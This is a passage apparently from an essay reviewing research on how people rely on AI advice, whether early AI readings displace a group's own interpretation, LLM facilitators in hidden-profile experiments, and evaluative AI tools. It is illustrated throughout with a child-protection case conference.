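For each case $i$, $CA_i$ is 1 if the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and $CAIR_i$ is 1 if she then switched to the right answer. $IA_i$ is 1 if she was right at first and the AI was wrong, and $CSR_i$ is 1 if she then kept her answer. Otherwise, all four are 0. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

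Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Relative AI reliance was only 30%, while relative self-reliance was 72%, so participants were much better at keeping a correct answer than at accepting a correction. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance barely changed. Results vary considerably between tasks. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong advice only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

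The same name can refer to different measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance and 10 measured relative AI reliance. Its appendix defines over-reliance as the number of times people changed a right first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, divided by the number of times they and the AI initially disagreed. A 20% rate under this definition does not mean the same thing as it would under the usual one.

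### Two teams that the scores misjudge

Imagine two teams that each handle the same 100 cases with the same AI. The AI reads 90 of the cases correctly and 10 incorrectly, and it prints a confidence rating beside each reading.

Team A accepts any reading with a high rating and works out the case itself only when the rating is low. It copies all 90 correct readings. Nine of the ten errors have low ratings, so the team rejects them and finds the right answer. When researchers ask for a first answer, Team A writes down whatever the referral letter suggests, which is right half the time. Team B studies every file before it looks at the AI's reading. Of the 90 cases the AI reads correctly, Team B gets 80 right on its own and lets the AI correct it in seven more. Of the ten cases the AI gets wrong, Team B had already made the same mistake in eight and keeps its own right answer in two.

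| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Final readings that are correct | 99 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | 1/10 = 10% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 45/45 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 4/5 = 80% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Cases the team worked out itself | 9 | 100 |

(Team A's 4/5 assumes that the referral letter was right in the one case where the team accepted an error.)

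Team B scores very badly on over-reliance, although the AI didn't displace its interpretation. The relative measures give it a fair score because they exclude the eight shared mistakes. They don't help with Team A, whose first answers are only a formality. It scores very well, although in 91 cases nothing its members knew about the family affected the outcome. Team A also gets more cases right, which may justify how it works. But *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often conflate how people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are, and neither shows whose interpretation a decision reflects.

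Team B's shared mistakes are plausible. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which, when one person disagrees with the AI, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The simulation used more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. When the AI was wrong, the second person still gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time. Many of the tasks had only two possible answers, though, so any two judges who were wrong had to give the same answer. There are more ways to misread a family, so identical mistakes should be rarer.

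Reliance is even harder to count with LLMs. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone has relied on a model if she accepts its argument but not its recommendation, and they note that a model can also shape how people frame a problem during a conversation. They suggest, among other things, comparing people's drafts with the final text. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), an experiment on reading poems, similarly measured how much of the AI's wording appeared in participants' interpretations. Shared wording is good evidence of copying, but a group can adopt the AI's reading and express it in its own words, and two independently written accounts of the same short file will share many phrases anyway.

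### Three checks and where they fail

Scoring a group's conclusion as right or wrong doesn't detect displacement, so it makes sense to test what the conclusion depends on. Each of the following checks is a thought experiment, but someone could also run a version of it.

One way to test for displacement is to change the framing of a case while keeping the facts the same. Twenty conferences could receive a summary of Owen's case that opens with the mother's injections, and twenty similar conferences could receive one that opens with the neighbour's reports. If 15 conferences interpret the case as one of caring after the first version and only 6 do after the second, the framing determined the interpretation for a large share of the groups.

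This wouldn't show which groups were swayed, because a group that has already met can't come fresh to the other summary. It would also miss the effect of anything the two summaries have in common. If both leave out "when Dad's here", all forty groups might agree on a reading that the omission produced. A clerk's summary could sway people just as much, so a fair test needs some groups with a human-written summary and some with only the files. Responding to framing isn't always a mistake, since members may reasonably take the order of the facts as a sign of what the writer thought important.

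**The chair can ask members to defend their interpretation without the AI.** *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends this for researchers, because colleagues can see whether a scientist can defend her interpretation on her own, but not whether she formed it before or after asking an AI. The chair of Owen's conference could put the page away and ask why the group thinks Owen is a carer and what would change its mind.

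*ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this check, on preparing for humanitarian negotiations. In it, 800 people had 15 minutes with 15 documents about food aid for a refugee camp. Some received a finished AI analysis, while others built one step by step by questioning an AI. Everyone then lost access to the AI and the documents and answered written questions. The two groups covered a similar share of what experts thought a good answer should contain. The step-by-step group scored 3.2 points higher, but the uncertainty range included no difference.

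Perhaps people can absorb a finished analysis well enough to argue from it. The participants had also kept their notes, transcripts and AI analyses beside them, so they may only have been repeating what was in front of them. A stricter version of the check would take those away too. Even then, a clever advocate could defend an interpretation she was given five minutes earlier, while the social worker who felt that "something about it bothered me" might fail to defend a doubt that was her own. The check tests whether people understand an interpretation, which they can do even when it has displaced their own.

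Asking people whether the result feels like theirs is not a sensitive enough test of whether AI has displaced their interpretation. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found that people disowned work in which they had only approved an AI's suggestions and regarded work they had led or rewritten as their own. But Ma and colleagues found no detectable difference in felt ownership between people who received the finished analysis and people who directed its development, and the sense of being in control was almost the same with and without AI.

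**One test is whether a fact known to only one member can still change the result.** Suppose only the doctor knows about the Sunday injections, the files don't mention them, and the AI's page presents the missed Mondays as the father's fault. If she tells the group about the injections, but the interpretation would stay the same whatever she said, her evidence has stopped counting. This test comes closest to the definition of displacement. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) sets a similar requirement that new material be able to change the standing of an interpretation, even one that has already circulated in finished form.

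In hiring, people can exercise real judgement and still fail this check. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a process in which an AI ranks the applicants and removes some before any human sees them. The managers then interview and choose freely, but only among those who remain. A manager who knows that a rejected applicant once rescued a similar project never gets a chance to say so. Cho and colleagues mention leaving the final interpretation to humans as one safeguard. This process does that, but too late to help the rejected applicant.

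The check has limits. Some private facts shouldn't change the result, and someone needs an independent reading of the case to know which ones should. Groups also ignored their members' private facts long before LLMs existed, so groups that use AI have to be compared with similar groups that don't. A group can also pass the check while the AI is still doing the interpreting, for example if the doctor types her fact into the AI and the group adopts whatever revised page it returns.

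### Whether an early reading displaces the group's own

Cheng and Houben worry most about the moment when an AI's reading arrives. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. At the start, a group's understanding is vague, and its members haven't yet pooled what they know.
2. An AI can hand them a finished reading at that stage.
3. People who meet a finished reading before they have settled on their own tend to adopt it.
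4. The discussion afterwards doesn't undo this, because members look for facts that fit and keep the others to themselves.
5. The group therefore ends up with the AI's reading instead of its own, and its members' evidence and reasons no longer shape the result.

The opening claim holds more for the group than for its members. The police officer in Owen's case may arrive with a firm theory about the father, and an experienced professional often recognises a familiar kind of case at once. But at the start it is unclear how the four partial accounts fit together.

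An AI can deliver a finished interpretation early, as GPT-4 did, but the people who set it up decide whether it should. Li and colleagues suggest that humans might lead data gathering. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026), citing earlier work, says that analysts resist structure from an AI early on but welcome it later as a check. It proposes that a model contribute only when asked, and only provisional suggestions. A group could also decide before consulting the AI.

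The argument depends mostly on the claim that people adopt a finished interpretation when they are given one. The most striking recent evidence is *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments to moral dilemmas. Its 165 participants answered 18 questions like "should one person die to save several?" Before answering 12 of these, some participants heard six actors on a video call all give an answer that went against the usual view. Others heard such an answer from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, either with or without a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. A control group heard no answers.

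The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the unanimous actors, and clearly more than the AI that gave none. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. Their spoken answers differed from these 56% of the time in the group with human actors, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people only went along with the human majority but were persuaded by the AI. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons admitted to getting something of a hint, yet felt like the sole author of the decision.

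This supports the idea that a reasoned AI answer can sway people on questions where one might expect them to trust themselves. It is weaker evidence about early readings, because nobody gave an answer before hearing the AI, so the experiment can't show that the timing mattered. Participants faced the AI individually and had no colleagues' facts to pool, and the "AI" was a set of recordings. With nobody to embarrass them, people may have had no motive to say one thing and write another, which would produce the 2.6% without any deep change of mind. The conformity index is also puzzling, because its baseline comes from the control group, whose answers the AI opposed, yet closeness to that baseline is counted as conformity.

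Most experiments on reliance don't test the early-reading argument, because participants make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Berger and colleagues also had people judge first, and found that when the AI was right and disagreed with that judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Such results seem to contradict the argument, but if anything they suggest that having a reading of one's own gives some protection.

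There is less evidence that discussion fails to undo an early reading, and some evidence suggests that it can undo one. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), researchers expected a persuasive AI to make a group conform too soon. The AI played a detective who offered tentative hypotheses, but the group kept questioning them and even united against the AI. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that people with a finished analysis mostly asked the AI to simplify information they already had, while those who built one up asked a wider range of analytical questions. An early reading may therefore narrow the questions people ask, even when it doesn't determine their answers. In both versions, people seldom asked the AI to check or challenge the analysis.

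Even if all of this is true, it shows only that the group ends up holding the AI's reading, and people can adopt a reading for good reasons. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the predictions were highly accurate whenever all five AI advisers agreed, and participants who went along with them did well. But a good track record is a reason to trust the AI that doesn't depend on what the doctor knows about Owen's mother. If the conference openly relies on the track record, it has delegated the case. The AI has influenced the members if they check the page against what each of them knows and then agree with it. It has displaced their interpretation if they adopt its reading without doing either. None of these experiments tested whether a fact known to only one member could still change the group's mind after an early AI reading. Displacement is therefore a plausible risk, greatest when the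 AI gives reasons and nobody has yet committed to a view, but its size is unknown.

A senior colleague who speaks first can displace a group's interpretation in much the same way as an AI. Groups that worry about AI doing this should also worry about their loudest member. The research that Cheng and Houben cite on premature insights studied people working with other people, and in the moral dilemmas the human majority influenced people at least as much as the AI did. If a consultant's opening remark stops the doctor from mentioning the injections, Owen is as badly off as if an AI had made the remark.

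Two differences remain between an AI and a respected consultant. If Venerina and colleagues are right about the private answers, people who give in to colleagues often keep their own view, so a chair can recover it by asking everyone to write it down. People whom an AI has persuaded would have no hidden dissent to write down. This is tentative, because six strangers on a video call are not much like one respected consultant. The other difference is scale. A consultant who sees neglect everywhere affects the meetings she attends. If dozens of councils buy the same system, and it has a slight tendency to describe children like Owen as carers, it can bias all their conferences in the same direction, and nobody at any one conference would notice.

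## AI that guides the discussion without judging the case

A facilitator runs a discussion but has no say in the decision. Using AI in this role is attractive because an AI that has formed no interpretation of a case can't pass one on to the group. When the chair of Owen's conference says, "We've got twenty minutes left and we haven't heard from the doctor," she makes a process intervention, which shapes how the group talks without judging the options. If she says, "This sounds like a young carer to me," she makes a content intervention, because she has added her own interpretation of the case. In *Meeting Facilitation*, Miranda and Bostrom (1999) studied how each type of facilitation affects participation and conflict in meetings.

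Phillips and Phillips (1993), in *Faciliated work groups*, held that the facilitator's main role concerns the group's process. In their view, a working group has an emotional life, and each member feels some tension between what is best for the group and what he or she wants. A facilitator watches what people say and do, attends to the relationships between them and to her own feelings, and intervenes only to keep the group working on its task. Phillips and Phillips were happy for computers to handle the information so that the facilitator could watch the group. But they thought that observing, attending to feelings and intervening "cannot, of course, be carried out by computers".

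An LLM can now do part of this. It can follow a typed discussion, notice that one person has contributed nothing and ask her a question. It can't tell from a transcript that the doctor looked down at the table when the police officer spoke. Two large experiments have tested whether the part it can do helps groups make better decisions, and their results differed. Both used a hidden profile task, in which group members had to pool facts that each held alone.

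### Why groups miss what their members know

Suppose a hiring committee of three has to choose between Anna and Ben. All three know from the application forms that Anna has ten years' experience and a specialist qualification. Each also knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't. One has heard from his last manager that frightened families open the door to him, another has read an excellent court report he wrote, and the third knows that he speaks Polish, as many of the clients do. If every merit counts equally, each member sees Anna ahead two to one, even though together they know of three merits for Ben and two for Anna.

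A vote without discussion would be unanimous for Anna. Discussion may not change that, because any of three people can bring up a fact about Anna, while only one person can bring up each fact about Ben. If every member mentions each fact she knows with a probability of one half, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{a fact all three know comes up}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{7}{8}, \qquad P(\text{a fact one member knows comes up}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

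All three members will see Ben ahead only if all three mention what they know about him, and the probability of that is one in eight. If only two speak up, those two see a tie, with two merits on each side, and only the member who kept quiet can see that Ben is ahead.

In real groups, people also arrive with a favourite option. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) recounts the original 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when the same information was spread among them. Members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and some groups compare preferences without discussing the facts at all.

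Sharing facts helps groups make better decisions. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, cite an analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies in which pooling members' unique facts correlated at 0.56 with decision quality. They also cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail even if they exchanged every fact, because people give more weight to facts that fit their first preference. One of the more effective remedies they describe is to have groups exchange facts before preferences, which needs no technology. Groups that had to do this found the best option 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that exchanged preferences first.

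A facilitator therefore has to get members to say what they know, and then somehow get the group to use it.

### More facts and the same decision

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2026) recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member had about half of the 30 facts about the cities. With one point for each favourable fact and minus one for each unfavourable fact, one city, Eldoron, scored 6 on all 30 facts and another, Myloria, scored 2. But on each member's facts alone, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2, so all five began with facts that favoured the wrong city.

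Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message at the start urging everyone to share what they knew. A third set had a human facilitator, who was a sixth participant with a page of instructions. The remaining groups had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as their facilitator. The core instructions for both kinds of facilitator were to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep a "scoreboard" of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities.

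| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | LLM facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added at least one new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts raised favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the LLM facilitator raised 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They didn't send more messages. The extra facts apparently came from people who would otherwise have added nothing. The LLM addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants were grateful to be prompted, but one felt "a bit pressured" and singled out.

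The decisions didn't improve. The differences in the bottom row of the table are small enough to be chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the 95% range for the LLM's effect runs from roughly 23 percentage points worse than no help to 6 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible but a large one is very unlikely.

The middle row shows more clearly what went wrong. In 63% of the LLM's groups, the facts already in the chat added up to a win for Eldoron, yet only 23% of the groups chose it. Points in Myloria's favour were much more strongly associated with the final choice than points in Eldoron's. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members kept paying most attention to the city they had liked at the start. They also note that their scoring is only a benchmark, since a group may reasonably care more about transport than about friendly residents. Unusual priorities could explain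 some of the gap, but they should move groups towards Eldoron about as often as away from it.

### A facilitator that waits for a reason to speak

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) reported a better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They put 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group chose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes. All three members saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and that each would earn a bonus if all three voted for that person.

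The facilitator, built on GPT-5, had three possible moves. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or object to an emerging consensus by making the case for another candidate. After each new message, one call to the model scored how helpful each move would be at that moment, from 0 to 100. The instructions for scoring listed cues. Repetition and several topics running in parallel raised the score for a summary, a silent member raised the score for a nudge, and quick agreement without any challenge raised the score for an objection. A recent move of the same type lowered its score. If $s_k$ is the score of move $k$, the rule was

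$$k^* = \arg\max_k s_k, \qquad \text{make move } k^* \text{ only if } s_{k^*} > 70.$$

Suppose after a dozen messages two members have settled on one candidate and the third has written only "ok". The model might score a nudge at 85, an objection at 75 and a summary at 20, so it would write a nudge. If the nudge had scored 65 and the others lower, it would have posted nothing. The model discarded its message and started again if anyone posted while it was writing. The threshold for posting came from trial conversations and the scoring guide, which described 60 to 70 as a "moderate need", so another value might work better.

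In a third of the groups, the facilitator posted its messages to everyone. In another third, each member had a facilitator whose messages only they could see. The rest had no facilitator. The vote was unanimous for the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of groups in each facilitated condition. The estimated gain is rough, with a 95% range of about 4 to 44 percentage points, but it is a real improvement in a task where many earlier attempts had failed.

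It is less clear whether the facilitator helped groups find the right answer or helped them agree. Either could raise the score, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Córdova and colleagues report separately that facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose (odds ratios of 4.11 and 4.75). With 46 groups in each condition, only one set of whole-number counts fits those ratios.

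| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private facilitator | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Among groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator, 70% with private ones and 68% with a shared one. The facilitator hardly changed how often a unanimous group was right, but greatly reduced the number of groups that stayed split. The additional agreement is still worth having, because it was mostly on the right candidate, and three people agreeing at random would be right only a third of the time. But slightly more groups also agreed on the wrong candidate. In a case conference, the chair can at least see from a split vote that something remains unresolved.

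Córdova and colleagues checked which members had seen enough exceptional ratings, on their own sheets or in the chat, to put the right candidate ahead. In 11 facilitated groups no member had, yet six of those groups chose the right candidate, as did one of eight such groups without a facilitator. These numbers are tiny, and the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, something other than pooled facts influenced the facilitated groups, possibly the facilitator's own arguments.

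### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference is probably what members believed at the start. In the city task, everyone's facts favoured the same wrong option. In the hiring task, each candidate was favoured by one member's facts, so the group began in disagreement, with one member already favouring the best candidate. The hiring task isn't strictly a hidden profile as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that nobody can identify the best option from her own information.

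In their own experiment, students chose an airline pilot from four candidates, working in groups of three formed according to whom they preferred beforehand. When all three preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups found the right one. When members disagreed but were all wrong, 26% did, and when they disagreed and one of them was right, 62% did. Groups that began in disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and raised 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. In one of the groups that began in agreement, the members told each other whom they preferred, saw that it was the same person, and stopped without mentioning any facts.

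On this account, the LLM in the city task had to change a conviction that five people shared, while the one in the hiring task had to help three people settle an argument. A facilitator that tracks who has said what suits the second job, and the table of unanimous votes is consistent with this explanation. But the explanation also implies that the hiring task should have been easier for unaided groups, and they did about equally well in the two experiments, at 31% and 33%. The scoring may explain this, since the city experiment needed only a majority and the hiring experiment needed all three votes.

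The facilitators also had different information. The shared facilitator in the hiring task had a record of which member held information about teaching, funding and so on, though not the ratings, so it could direct each question to the right person. GPT-4o in the city task had only what people had typed. Earlier research that Nicholson and colleagues review found that groups share more and decide better when it is clear who knows what, so the record may have helped the hiring groups a good deal. Professionals could easily give an AI the same advantage, for example by telling it that the doctor treats Owen's mother.

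The hiring groups also knew how to choose a candidate once they had the facts. They only had to count exceptional ratings, and the facilitator's summaries listed the count for each candidate. A city group with a complete list of pros and cons still had to decide how much each one mattered.

The city facilitator spoke on a schedule, in messages averaging 79 words, and participants rated it more distracting than the human facilitators, whose messages averaged nine. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that speaking less does no harm. The researchers had an LLM study 432 real group conversations and write its own rules for facilitation, including when to stay silent. They then tested the LLM with these rules in 462 new conversations, in which groups of three discussed policy, negotiated over money or picked a charity. It sent about a quarter fewer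 messages than facilitators with instructions written by experts, with similar results on the tasks, and participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking. The two sets of conversations came from separate studies, so differences between the participants may explain part of this, and none of the tasks had a right answer.

The hiring experiment also used a newer model and smaller groups. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Using the hiring facilitator in the city task would be a fairly direct way to find out, and Alsobay and colleagues have released their software and data.

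### Private messages and shared ones

The private and shared facilitators each produced 26 correct groups out of 46, but the experiment is small enough that either could be better by as much as 20 percentage points.

Shared and private facilitators seem to have worked differently. Groups with a shared facilitator disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators disclosed 1.9, a difference from groups without one that could be due to chance, but they repeated facts that everyone already knew only about half as often, after adjusting for how much they talked. Participants preferred the shared version on all eight questions about the facilitator, most clearly on whether they felt they were collaborating with it. Some participants with a private facilitator disliked knowing that it was sending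 their colleagues different messages.

This is a serious complaint for professionals. If each person at Owen's conference receives a private summary, and the police officer's says more about the father than the doctor's does, the two may leave with different understandings of what the meeting established and no way to notice. The private facilitators in the hiring task also had instructions to build objections around each member's own information, so three people could receive three different arguments.

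Private messages have an advantage when embarrassment is the problem. A teacher who has been silent for half an hour may respond better to a quiet question sent only to her than to a public "we haven't heard from you". Córdova and colleagues mention earlier work in which private nudges were more effective than public ones. An AI could sensibly nudge people privately and show every summary to the whole group, although neither experiment tried this combination.

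### What the experiments leave out

The participants in both experiments were strangers who met once, in a text chat, and had nothing to lose by speaking. In the city task, their only reason to withhold information was the effort of sharing it. The doctor at Owen's conference has a good reason to withhold what she knows about the Sunday injections, because it is confidential medical information about the mother. An AI that urges everyone to share all they know would press her to disclose it before she has decided whether she may. A teacher who defers to a police officer stays silent for a different reason, and inviting the teacher to speak more often may not change that.

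The researchers also knew the answers to the tasks in advance, and the meaning of the facts was already settled. "Exceptional in teaching" always counts in a candidate's favour, whereas the clean flat in Owen's case is open to interpretation. Much of the work in a case conference is deciding what a fact is evidence for, and neither experiment tested whether a facilitator helps with that.

Neither study included a trained facilitator. The human facilitators in the city experiment were ordinary participants, and nearly a quarter of them never addressed a group member directly, so outperforming them is weak evidence of how an LLM would compare with an experienced chair. The researchers reasonably reply that most meetings have no facilitator, and Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. That argument holds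 for a hiring panel in a small charity, but Owen's conference already has a chair, and she would want to know whether an LLM adds anything to her own efforts.

### Whether a summary or a nudge can be neutral

Even an accurate AI summary can favour one candidate if it comes too early. Partway through the committee's discussion of Anna and Ben, members have mentioned both of Anna's strengths but only one of Ben's. An AI posts the summary "Anna: two strengths. Ben: one." This suggests that Anna is ahead, but after two more people have spoken and raised more of Ben's strengths, an equally accurate summary would favour Ben. Since facts that everyone knows tend to come up first, early summaries will tend to favour whatever the group already believed.

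In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured how LLM facilitators affected group decisions about real money. Across two experiments, 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide donations among charities. In the larger experiment, with 675 people, discussions had either an LLM that mainly summarised, an LLM that looked for problems such as premature agreement, or no facilitator. Neither LLM made groups agree significantly more. But compared with discussions without a facilitator, the share of donations going to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summariser and 5.5 points lower with the other LLM.

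Nobody had instructed the LLMs to favour or oppose any charity. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think repetition caused the shift. When one person suggested an unusual split, the LLM restated it along with the others, and the group then had to consider it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. The shift wasn't necessarily for the worse, because there is no correct way to divide money among charities. But it does show that restating what people have said can change the outcome while agreement, the usual measure, stays about the same.

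Participants mostly preferred to have a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But they took turns just as unequally as before, and wrote slightly fewer messages themselves. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The city experiment did find broader participation, perhaps because its LLM kept calling on people by name. A group that wants to know whether everyone has had a say should count contributions, because members' impressions can be wrong.

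A nudge also steers the discussion, even if the AI has no opinion about Owen. If the AI asks the doctor whether she has anything to add, the conference will probably hear about the injections and move towards the caring reading. If it turns to the police officer first, the conference will hear about the shouting. A more pointed question, such as whether anything happens on Sundays that might affect Mondays, suggests most of a reading by itself.

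So neither a human chair nor an AI can be strictly neutral. A group can still set a weaker standard, that the facilitator should influence its decision only through what the members themselves know. If the doctor mentions the injections because an AI called on her, and the group changes its mind because of them, its interpretation is based on her evidence. A nudge usually meets this standard, and a summary does if members read it critically and correct it. That is easier when they can all see the summary and each fact is labelled with the name of the person who supplied it.

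The objections in the hiring experiment are harder to defend as process interventions. The facilitator was instructed to choose a rival to the group's favourite and "provide strong reasons" for that person. It could use only facts from the discussion, but it chose the rival and made the argument itself. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a human devil's advocate made better decisions, so the objections may well have been what helped in the hiring experiment, where 56% of participants with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one received at least one. No group had only summaries and nudges, so the rise from 32.6% to 56.5% can't be credited to an AI that only guided the discussion.

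## AI that offers evidence, rival readings and objections

An AI can contribute content to a discussion without offering a conclusion, as the hiring facilitator did with its objections. Suppose an AI recommends that Owen's conference refer him to a service for young carers. The four professionals can accept or reject this, but if they reject it, they are no closer to a decision. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely hypotheses or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. A person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it.

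The police officer could ask the system about violence. It would show her the evidence for it (the neighbour's reports and the two stories about the bruise) and the evidence against it (the missed Mondays follow the mother's injections). She could also ask specifically what evidence favours violence over caring.

Miller had seen researchers attach explanations to AI recommendations for years, with disappointing results. Kornowicz (2024) writes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that Miller thought people paid little attention to these explanations. He also thought recommendations took control away from people in serious, infrequent decisions, where they most need it.

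### A prototype for diagnosing skin cancer

Zheng and colleagues built their prototype on data-frame theory, in which facts and frames shape each other. The system is "mixed-initiative", meaning that either the doctor or the AI can take the next step. The model first identifies features in a magnified photograph of a mole, then predicts a diagnosis from those features alone, so the diagnosis can change if the doctor corrects a feature.

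The AI begins by *extracting evidence*. It reports on seven features that dermatologists use, such as streaks and the pattern of pigment, and uses a heatmap to show which part of the image each finding is based on. The doctor can correct any feature she thinks the AI has misread. If she notices something the AI hasn't listed, she can mark the area, and the AI suggests what it might be.

Next, the AI *retrieves hypotheses*. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that lists enough candidates to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. An ambiguous mole therefore gets a longer list. In the paper's example, melanoma appears on the list only after the doctor refines the evidence. She can also add another diagnosis from a menu.

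The AI then scores the possible diagnoses and shows the features for and against each one. Features the doctor has confirmed are blue, and those she hasn't checked are grey. She can remove a feature or move it to the other side.

This is still a proposal, which Zheng and colleagues planned to test with dermatologists. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) offers a similar skin-cancer tool as free software, but nobody had tested it when Kornowicz reviewed the field that November. Collaborative causal sensemaking is also only a proposal, in which people and an AI would build and revise a shared model of what causes what.

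### What people did with the evidence

Miller helped to run the first controlled test of his idea. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measured how strongly a fact $x$ supports a hypothesis $h$ by its weight of evidence:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \bar{h})}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ stands for all the other hypotheses on the list. A positive weight supports $h$ and a negative one counts against it. If the facts are independent, their weights can be added.

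The researchers asked 302 laypeople whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence on all three prices but no answer. Under-reliance is how often people disagreed with the AI when it was right. The Brier score measures accuracy and penalises confident mistakes, and a lower score is better.

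| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The evaluative group did best overall and took no longer than the others. But the AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people follow it less. If $a$ is the share of cases the AI gets right, and people's habits stayed the same, the two designs would produce equally many of these two mistakes when

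$$(1-a)(73.9-53.3) = a\,(24.4-17.8), \quad \text{so} \quad a \approx 0.76.$$

If the AI had been right more often than that, the plain recommendation would have done better in this respect, although people might change their habits as they learned how good the AI was.

In a follow-up, 95 other people explained their answers in writing, and those in the evaluative group referred to the AI's evidence more often than the other participants did. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and everyone in that group chose medium, but the actual price was high.

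Kornowicz got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and health. People in the evaluative group had to click a button to see the AI's evidence for or against an above-median income. They had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation, though these differences could be due to chance. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. The group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the strangers when explaining their decisions, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. Evidence from an AI may therefore draw attention away from the case, even when no recommendation comes with it.

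Differences in design could explain why the two studies' results differ. Le and colleagues showed people the evidence, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. His AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, close to the accuracy at which the advantage in the house-price experiment would disappear. His question also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and showing both sides came close to recommending an answer.

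Longer explanations don't seem to help either. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, had 284 people predict incomes or reoffending with recommendations from a statistical model. For some, GPT-4 added an analysis of how each fact might have led to the recommendation. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw them one at a time or all together. GPT-4 had no information about how the model reached its recommendations, so the reasons it gave were plausible but may not have been the model's.

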